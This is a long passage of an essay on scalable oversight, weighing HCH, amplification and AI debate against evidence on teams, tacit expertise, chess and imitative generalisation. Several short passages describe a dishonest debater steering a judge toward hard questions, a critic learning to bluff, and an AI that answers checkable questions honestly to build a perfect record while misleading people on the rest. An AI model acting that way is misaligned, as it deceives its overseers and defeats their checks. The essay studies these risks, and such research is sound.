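Wei Dai, who had studied economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient, pointed out that these theories depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear. Real employees also cost money, so organisations have to economise on coordinators. HCH, as an unlimited tree of copies, would have neither problem. Dai doubted HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth had drawn too confident a conclusion from human institutions.

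Wentworth answered that passing on information is difficult even among people who agree. Prices, for example, give people a reason to use resources well, but they also show which resources are scarce, and people with a shared goal would still need to know that. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly trying to help each other, and they still had many coordination problems.

Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They eventually dropped the rules and charged each other $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Everyone trusted the others to report their risks honestly, but the price still saved a lot of time because each person could use it to judge how much a risk would affect the rest of the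 house.

Dai replied that communication overhead might not matter in a tree with unlimited free labour. That is a fair answer to the shared house example, where the residents knew what they needed to find out and the only problem was the time it took. It works less well for Byrnes's laser example, because extra copies of the specialist could study the laser for centuries without asking about the algorithm if nothing in their subquestion suggests that it matters.

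Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents that all ran the same model and had no careers to protect. The agents still sometimes left a safety problem for someone else to fix. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program helped, and the result doesn't settle what better procedures could achieve. But it counts against the idea that identical workers would automatically avoid the failures of human organisations.

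Wentworth also worried that persuasive errors would spread up the tree. Someone far down might ignore their subquestion and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is compelling, the person above passes it on, whether or not it is true. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those that people found hardest to resist, even if everyone in the tree was doing their best.

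Shah agreed that this could become a major problem but knew of no good evidence that it alone makes teams useless. Another commenter suggested that the tree would be less vulnerable if its members could often run experiments, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic in that case. Someone who claims that a bridge will fall is easier to ignore if a colleague can test a model of the bridge. Many of the questions people want to ask advanced AI systems cannot be tested this way.

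### Experiments on groups and individuals

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century without settling which do better, and Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues explain why in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*. Some studies find that groups do better because their members share out the effort, copy good solutions or correct each other's mistakes. Others find that groups do worse because people work less hard, fall into groupthink or quarrel. Each experiment used its own tasks, incentives and time limits to test its own hypothesis, so nobody can say how the results fit together.

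A fair comparison needs the same number of people on each side, so researchers usually compare a team with an equal number of individuals working alone. Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and two co-authors did this in 2021 with a puzzle in which people assign students to rooms, trying to get the highest score without breaking any constraints. The researchers could make the puzzle harder by adding students, rooms and constraints, all of which affect each other. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* reports that teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex versions of the puzzle, but not on simple ones.

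Five years later, a similar experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), 85 people worked on versions of the same puzzle, either alone or in groups of three. This time the groups talked over video instead of exchanging written messages. On simple puzzles, groups scored 100 per cent and individuals 94 per cent. On complex puzzles, groups scored 90 per cent and individuals 94 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

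The second result is much weaker than it looks. The analysis counted the 21 people who worked on the complex puzzles in groups separately, even though they formed only seven groups and each group had to agree on one answer. The researchers had planned to recruit 152 people. They also didn't measure how long anyone took, whereas the 2021 result was about efficiency. Nederhand and colleagues suggest that some members may have let the person sharing the screen do the work, but they collected no data on this.

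Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) studied much larger teams doing crisis mapping, in which volunteers turn reports of a disaster into a map for relief agencies. For *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, they recruited 258 online workers and divided them into 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Every team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines, pick out reports of damage and place them on a map. Team members shared the map, a table of events and chat rooms, and nobody told them how to organise themselves.

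People in the largest teams put in about 30 per cent less effort than people working alone. They also shifted to easier tasks, spending about half as much of their time classifying events and more of it dismissing irrelevant tweets. Many complained that there were too many people to coordinate. But the largest teams did about as well as a group of real volunteers who had worked on the same tweets for 12 hours.

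Mao and colleagues tested whether working together had helped by comparing teams with the pooled results of people who had worked alone. They scored each map on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real events and penalises false ones. Teams of 16 or more scored 0.535 on average, compared with 0.348 for pools of at least 16 individuals. With fewer people, the pools generally did better than the teams.

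The pools found a larger share of the real events at every size. They scored badly because wrong reports accumulated, as there are many ways to describe an event incorrectly and only one correct description. Team members could see each other's reports, so they could merge duplicates and correct mistakes, but nobody edited the pooled reports. In a factored system, someone would have had the job of combining the answers and might have removed many of the errors. The result is good evidence that people benefit from checking each other's work, but it doesn't show that they need to see the whole task to do so.

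The Polymath Project was equally open and tackled a much harder problem. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in large, high-dimensional grids. They succeeded within weeks. A contribution could be as small as one idea in a comment, but everyone could read the entire discussion, and some of the world's best mathematicians took part.

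In all of these cases, people worked on parts of a task but could see the whole. The experiments show that many people can sometimes do better together than apart, which counts against Wentworth's more pessimistic remarks. They don't support the stricter claim that strangers with one subquestion each could do the same. The results fit Byrnes's account fairly well, since he never doubted that a team could beat an individual if its members understood each other's work.

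### What carries over to debate

Wentworth dismissed debate in the same post, comparing it to an extremely long jury trial with superintelligent lawyers. He assumed that juries are unreliable and gave no figures for how often they go wrong. Most of the evidence from companies concerns dividing up the work of finding an answer, which debate doesn't ask people to do.

In a debate about Byrnes's device, one AI system could study the laser, the chip, the algorithm and the users' needs together, and then propose changing the algorithm, so the judge wouldn't have to think of the idea. The opponent might object that the new algorithm is too slow, and the judge would compare how long it takes with how long the users can wait. If that comparison settles the matter, the judge needs no experience of designing devices. But if changing the algorithm also affects the chip's temperature, which affects the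 laser, the judge may need to understand most of the device to decide whether the objection is serious.

Wentworth's point about the one subproblem that won't divide applies to debate in a different form. A debate follows only one path, which the opponent chooses, and in Harth's model the opponent heads for the statement that is hardest for the judge. If the path were chosen at random, most such subproblems might never come up. A dishonest debater who knew the judge couldn't assess how the chip and the laser affect each other would try to make the debate about that.

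Debate also gives up the advantage that Shah and Dai saw in copies with a common goal. The debaters are rewarded for opposite verdicts, so each gains by hiding whatever would help the other. Debate relies on the opponent to expose what a debater hides or distorts. This should help with the persuasive errors that worried Wentworth, because the opponent is rewarded for refuting them. But training also selects for arguments that persuade the judge, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their critic learned to bluff.

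Debate would probably improve the business owner's position. If two AI systems argued about a draft contract, one might point out that the supplier could end it with a month's notice. The owner may never have thought to ask about notice periods, but knows that finding another supplier would take six months, and so would see the danger at once. An ordinary lawyer might have missed it because the owner never mentioned how long finding a replacement would take. The debaters could miss it too if nothing they had read suggested that this supplier was unusually hard to replace, and the owner would then be choosing between two contracts with the same bad clause.

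## Expertise and intuition that experts cannot spell out

Wentworth's business owner could ask the lawyer what a clause meant and get an answer, but some experts can't fully explain their judgments. An auditor convinced that a supplier made up its invoices may be right but have little to tell a judge except that the books look wrong. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. A decomposition tree consists of statements that a judge can read and check, so an answer that rests on tacit knowledge may not have one.

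### Faces and bicycles

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can recognise a friend among a thousand strangers without being able to say how. The police can help a witness describe a face by showing them pictures of noses, chins and hairlines and asking which come closest, but Polanyi pointed out that the witness still can't say how they match a picture with a memory.

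Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) discusses how people ride a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve has to be tighter the further the bicycle leans and the slower it moves. Polanyi gave the exact rule, but few cyclists know it, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride.

A judge in a debate over whether someone can ride a bicycle has an easier task than a person learning to ride, because the judge could decide by watching the cyclist. A judge can't check a witness's claim "that's the man" in the same way. The judge has to trust the witness or ask for reasons, and the reasons may leave out most of what the witness knows.

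### Five seconds with a chessboard

Psychologists have measured some of this in chess players. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at each of several positions from the middle of real games, then had them try to rebuild it on an empty board. Each position had about 25 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner.

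The master's advantage therefore didn't come from a better general memory. Masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and remember each group as one item. Simon and Gilmartin estimated in the same year that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. The original experiment had only three players, and Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that masters also do slightly better on random positions, but the large difference on real positions has held up.

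A chess master who says that a position looks bad for White is comparing it with thousands of others. A judge learning one pattern a minute would need more than 160 hours to learn even 10,000 patterns. But masters can often defend a move by calculation. A pattern suggests the move, and the master then works out what happens if the opponent takes the knight or moves the king. If every reply leads to checkmate within three moves, a beginner who knows the rules can confirm it without having learned any patterns. The beginner cannot confirm an analysis that ends in a position only somewhat better for one side, because seeing that advantage requires the patterns.

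### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had long studied how confident experts go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but stock picking and long-range political forecasting do not, however confident the experts are.

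Kahneman and Klein also warned that skill at one task often doesn't extend to another. Auditors who are good with hard data, such as how much customers owe, may do much worse with signs of fraud. The auditor in this example is judging signs of fraud, and auditors seldom find out whether a suspicious supplier was really cheating and learn nothing from the cheats who escape notice. The conviction about the invoices may be tacit knowledge or a mistaken feeling that feedback has never corrected, and the auditor can't tell which from how strong it is.

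Some tacit knowledge is easier to explain than it first appears. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses on a ward for premature babies who could tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew up a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A list like that gives a judge something to check, although knowing it doesn't make an outsider as good as the nurses. A capable debater might be able to question an expert in the same way.

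### Describing a robber's face

Asking for reasons can also make an expert's judgement worse. In an experiment Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, and some then described the robber's face. Everyone later tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs, according to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) states that people who had described him did 25 per cent worse than people who had listed American states and their capitals instead.

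Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Schooler (2014) described the finding as "sometimes difficult to replicate". For the 2014 report, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues organised new versions of the experiment at many sites. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 per cent less likely to pick him than the comparison group, and those who described him after a 20-minute delay were 16 per cent less likely. The effect is real, but smaller than the original study suggested.

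One explanation is that the description forms a second, cruder memory that interferes with the visual one. Another is that describing a face makes people concentrate on separate features, whereas they normally recognise it as a whole. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* adds that the effect is most likely in people who can perceive more than they can describe, and doesn't occur when the two abilities are about equal.

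If the same applies to auditing, anyone who wants the auditor's opinion should ask for it before asking for reasons. An auditor who loses confidence after explaining an opinion might do so because of the explaining, not because the opinion was weak. A developer could take the answer from one copy of an AI debater and the explanation from another. But these studies tested people's memory for things they had seen, so they may not tell us much about auditing or AI systems.

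Descriptions can still convey a lot. In *Let's talk about faces*, two people each had one photograph and tried to work out by talking whether the photographs showed the same person. They were right 72 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent drop from the accuracy of people who could see both. The drop came entirely from pairs of different faces, which people tended to call a match. The researchers suspect that when one person described a feature, the other was inclined to see it in their own photograph too. A judge who hears that the descriptions on the invoices all sound alike might make the same mistake, though in a debate the opponent has a reason to point out the differences.

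### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related difficulty while criticising Christiano's plans for amplification. He argued that some understanding may take one mind so long to build up that no number of short contributions can replace it. Christiano answered him point by point.

Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that begin the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. Acceleration gives people some idea of what a second derivative is, but Yudkowsky couldn't think of a metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without a real grasp of calculus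 to use it in a design. Even if a good metaphor exists, he thought someone who doesn't understand calculus is very unlikely to come up with it.

The copies might still succeed by following rules they didn't understand, just as people with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program. The system as a whole would then understand something that none of its members did. Yudkowsky thought this would remove the reason for trusting the system, because even good people can't make sure that an idea serves good ends if they don't understand it.

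Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time. He based his case for safety on avoiding the particular kinds of optimisation that he thought cause trouble, rather than on adding up the good intentions of the parts. His aim was to combine weak agents in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimisation. Yudkowsky had described one example. If the system searched for whatever its members most approved of, a powerful enough search would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that amplification would fail in that case. He called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks.

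Ought's experiments didn't settle Yudkowsky's question, which was about copies that had not already learned a great deal of mathematics. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean don't settle it either, because they had all learned a great deal of it in training.

Debate avoids much of this difficulty because a debater can study calculus throughout training, and only the judge is short of time. If the debater claims that Hessian-free optimisation trains a network in half the time, the judge can train two networks and compare. A method's other effects are harder to discover. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run it and count the moves, but it might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, and no test with cubes would reveal that. An opposing debater could point to the lines of code responsible, and the judge would then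 have to understand why they produce a signal. The judge could perhaps learn that in a day, but a danger that comes from the optimisation method itself might take much longer to understand.

### Harth on ordinary thinking

Later in the series that contains the model of ideal debate, Harth suggested multiplying 12 by 17 in one's head and writing down every thought. Harth thought of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Each result, like the idea of starting with 10 × 17, arrived in a single step, and Harth could not observe how. Choosing a Christmas present for a friend works in much the same way, with questions such as what the friend has complained about recently. Harth conjectured that ordinary thinking is already factored cognition, in which the mind keeps producing subproblems and solving them.

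If that is right, someone who thinks about a problem for a century is also breaking it down, and "intuition" is a name for the individual steps. This partly answers the objection that insight is the opposite of decomposition. But Harth didn't think it was an adequate defense of HCH. A person who thinks for a long time can use each answer to choose a better question, and can do this millions of times, while someone in the HCH tree has time for only a few rounds.

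In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's progress by a fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If c is 10 per cent for someone in the tree, who gets full answers from the copies below, fifty questions multiply their progress by about 117. A person working alone, who thinks about each question for a few seconds, may gain only a thousandth as much from each, but a million questions multiply their progress by more than 10^43. Nobody has measured c, and real progress is much less regular, but the model still shows why starting with the wrong subquestions could matter more in a tree than in one long-lived mind.

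Harth also thought that people in the tree would lose too much by turning everything they learned into text, especially skills that take many examples to learn. Copies could ask other copies what to ask next, but finding the right question may take most of the effort. Harth gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would never get people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook if each had at most 30 minutes and didn't know the subject. In a later exchange, another researcher agreed that a small group probably couldn't do this without extra tricks, but thought amplification might still work with much larger trees.

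Harth was more hopeful about debate, because the debaters find the subquestions and following an argument seems to require only a limited set of skills. In one example, the debaters disagree about a proof in linear algebra that consists of seven claims. One of them is

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

A judge who remembers school algebra can check this by multiplying out the bracket, without knowing what λ stands for. Only two of the seven claims require an explanation of the field's own concepts. Harth thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that debate wouldn't fail for a fundamental reason, but noted that this was partly because it might fail for practical reasons first.

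The conjecture doesn't help with single steps that the judge can't perform. If the auditor glances at an invoice and something seems odd, there may be no smaller question to ask anyone else.

### Ramanujan and the row of houses

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, applies this worry to mathematics. It begins with a puzzle that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved for a friend. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The goal is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a chain of fractions within fractions, which solved the whole class of such problems at once. He said he knew what form the answer would take the minute he heard the question.

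HCH "epistemically dominates" an AI system if, roughly, it knows everything the system knows. An overseer that knows less might miss something the system could use against it. According to the post, explicit, verbal steps probably couldn't reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, but they are enough to verify the results.

The puzzle shows how different those two tasks can be. The condition on the houses works out as x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as

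(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, whose solutions come from the continued fraction for a square root, here the square root of 2. In the range given, the solution is n = 288 and x = 204. The judge can check this by addition alone, since the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. In debate, only a debater has to think of continued fractions, whereas in amplification someone in the tree has to think of them or find the answer by trying every street.

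One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that stories of his flashes of insight were exaggerated, since an experienced mathematician could see the Pell equation within a minute and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. In another famous story, Ramanujan remarks from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1 + 1,728 and 729 + 1,000). Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan had recorded this fact before he came to England, and that he worked out every step of his results. If so, his insight came from long practice, like the chess master's. This would make it less mysterious but no easier for a copy with 15 minutes to acquire.

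Another commenter questioned Christiano's assumption that if HCH needs a budget of N to simulate some computation, then k × N is enough to understand it, for some fairly small k. The commenter thought that understanding how an opaque theorem-prover works could take vastly more, because HCH might first have to develop new theory to explain why the prover's methods succeed. Someone else suggested that HCH could reject anything it fails to understand within the budget. That would be cautious, but it might rule out the most capable systems.

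Even in mathematics, a correct insight can be hard to verify. Ramanujan left many results without proofs, and other mathematicians took decades to work through them. Some of his early claims about prime numbers were wrong. In a debate about one of his unproved conjectures, the judge would have no simple check to perform, such as adding up house numbers, and could only rely on his track record.

### Trusting a record instead of reasons

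An AI system can learn from more data than anyone could read. Suppose a model was trained on ten million sets of accounts, along with what later happened to each company, and concludes that the supplier made up its invoices. That conclusion may rest on a vast number of tiny adjustments spread across a neural network, and there may be no short argument for it that a person could follow. If the model writes one anyway, the argument may have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion.

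In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers. This fits the worry that strong systems use ideas people don't have, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the deeper layers have to choose a move, and may discard information about the centre once the network has used it.

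A judge can ignore the reasoning and ask how often the model has been right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) takes a similar approach when a person must decide whether to accept a single model's answer. In the paper, acceptance depends only on the checks that the answer passes, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one half and the checks were independent, fewer than one false claim in 1,000 would pass ten checks.

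In a debate, a track record can be a leaf of the decomposition tree. Alice could say that the model has been right about 90 per cent of cheating suppliers and 90 per cent of honest ones, and the judge could look up the results. But the judge still has to work out what the record implies about this supplier. If 20 suppliers in every 1,000 cheat, the model flags 18 of them and also 98 of the 980 honest ones, so only about 16 per cent of the suppliers it flags are cheating. Bob would have an incentive to point this out, and the judge could follow the arithmetic without knowing how the model works.

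Nobody has a track record on many of the most important questions, such as whether a new kind of AI system will be safe in charge of a power grid, or how a treaty will affect the next 50 years. Success on other questions is limited evidence, since Kahneman and Klein found that skill often doesn't carry over even between closely related tasks. An AI system might also deceive people by honestly answering the questions it can tell they are able to check, which would make its record look perfect, and misleading them on the others.

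### A readable summary of the data

Barnes and Christiano worked on imitative generalisation, a way to turn what a model learns from data into something people can read. Barnes discussed it as a possible addition to debate in an interview with Filan (2021), and explained it in detail, using photographs of dogs, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Suppose every husky in a labelled set of photographs is standing on snow, and the model then has to label new photographs in which some huskies are on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the bottom half of the picture is white, it's a husky" both fit the first set perfectly. A person knows at once that the first rule is more sensible, but a neural network may well learn the second.

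Imitative generalisation searches for a text z, such as a guide to dog breeds, that gets the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the text, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability the person would assign to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ after reading the text. No one could read every candidate text, so models learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns from their labels. In the husky example, both rules predict the original labels equally well, so the wolf rule wins if people find it 1,000 times as plausible. The snow rule could then win only by making the original labels more than 1,000 times as probable as the wolf rule does.

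One reader asked how imitative generalisation differed from training a model to make predictions and penalising any explanation that sounded suspicious. A model's explanation need not match the reasoning that produced its prediction. With imitative generalisation, people use the text to make the predictions, so the text has to contain the knowledge that makes those predictions accurate. Applied to the ten million sets of accounts, the method might produce a handbook on false invoices that Alice could quote to the judge.

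The handbook could be far too long to read. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help people find the relevant parts, but that would rely on decomposition again. Finding the right text for the handbook is also difficult, because a training program can't adjust words gradually as it adjusts a network's weights. The reader who had asked about suspicious explanations also objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, and that the many claims in a long handbook would affect one another. The reply was that people might only need to judge whether a change makes the handbook more or less plausible.

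Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that language may be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. Teaching someone to recognise a husky is probably much easier with a few pictures than with a description. A guide could include diagrams, but these work because people are naturally good at seeing, and it is much less clear what would help them understand how proteins fold.

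Barnes also describes a version in which the text comes with a neural network and notes on what its parts do. A blind person could then identify a husky from the parts that detect fur, tails and pointed ears, without working through the picture pixel by pixel. This works only if the notes are true. If a note said "husky detector" beside a part that detected snow, the labels for the original photographs would be just as accurate. Someone who understood the network well enough could catch the mistake by noticing that ears and fur had no effect on that part.

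Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* later said it would be an understatement that some details still needed work. Even a finished version would leave uncertainty about questions that have no track record. People could see which assumptions they were using to get from known cases to new ones, which is an advantage over trusting an opaque model, but they couldn't check whether those assumptions held in the new cases.

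### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn concepts from a superhuman system that couldn't explain them in words. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. The researchers searched its network for concepts that seemed to go beyond human play, and kept those they could teach to another network with example positions.

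Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, although the researchers describe a case in which the lesson failed. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and small. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

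The results are encouraging evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. They don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. The grandmasters also learned from examples, as Polanyi might have expected, and could relate them to decades of chess experience. A typical debate judge would be closer to Chase and Simon's beginner. Debaters could show the judge examples too, but each would choose examples that favored its own side.

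### Chess advice from liars

*Deception Chess*, a pair of informal games from 2023, put a weaker player in a position more like a judge's. The player had to beat a computer with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the computer to win.

Alex, the weaker player, won the first game. The advisers suggested many moves that he would never have considered but could recognise as good, and he found judging moves much easier than thinking of them. He was much worse at judging the advisers. At the end, he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to win his trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the opportunity never arose.

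On move 21, the honest adviser wanted Alex to put his queen on a central square. A liar made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there, and Alex moved it elsewhere. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the liar had accidentally saved him from a serious mistake. On move 30, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that would have led to a simple win. It looked like a sacrifice, which made everyone suspicious, and Alex rejected it. Because he judged each move on its merits, Alex didn't have to know who was honest, but he also turned down good advice he couldn't understand.

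The second game had a wider gap in skill, and the weaker player, Max, who was new to chess, lost. With time running out, he took a rook with his knight and lost his queen, although the honest adviser insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder. Max also had trouble with chess notation and thought there was only one liar, so his inexperience wasn't the only cause. But the organiser noticed that the advisers could hardly discuss positions more than a move or two ahead with him. They had to argue from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. The organiser never ran a third game, so these results are only anecdotes.

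*AI debate* (2023) describes written debates about chess positions in which its author played the AI systems on both sides. In one debate with a fixed text, three readers chose between two moves for Black. All three picked the weaker move, including one with a rating of 2100, well above the level the debate was meant for. The two moves were close in strength, so this is weak evidence that the debate misled them. One reader explained that they had favoured the honest side until it gave a long sequence of moves that was impossible to follow, and then took the complexity as a sign of deception. Barnes and Christiano's physics judges faced the same problem with long arguments, since both honest and dishonest ones can be too complicated to check.

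In another debate, a reader could question both sides about a position in which White was to move. The reader tested several possibilities and bluffed by claiming to distrust both sides, but ended up about 75 per cent confident in the deceptive side and chose its move. According to a chess engine, the honest side's move would have left White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns, while the deceptive side's move left White two pawns behind. The reader had never asked the honest side about the pawn capture that made the chosen move a blunder.

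The rules allowed each side to answer only the reader's questions, not the other side's claims. In a proper debate, the honest side could have named the capture without waiting for a question. Even that might not have convinced the reader, who later went through the position with an engine and, six moves after the capture, still couldn't see why Black was winning.
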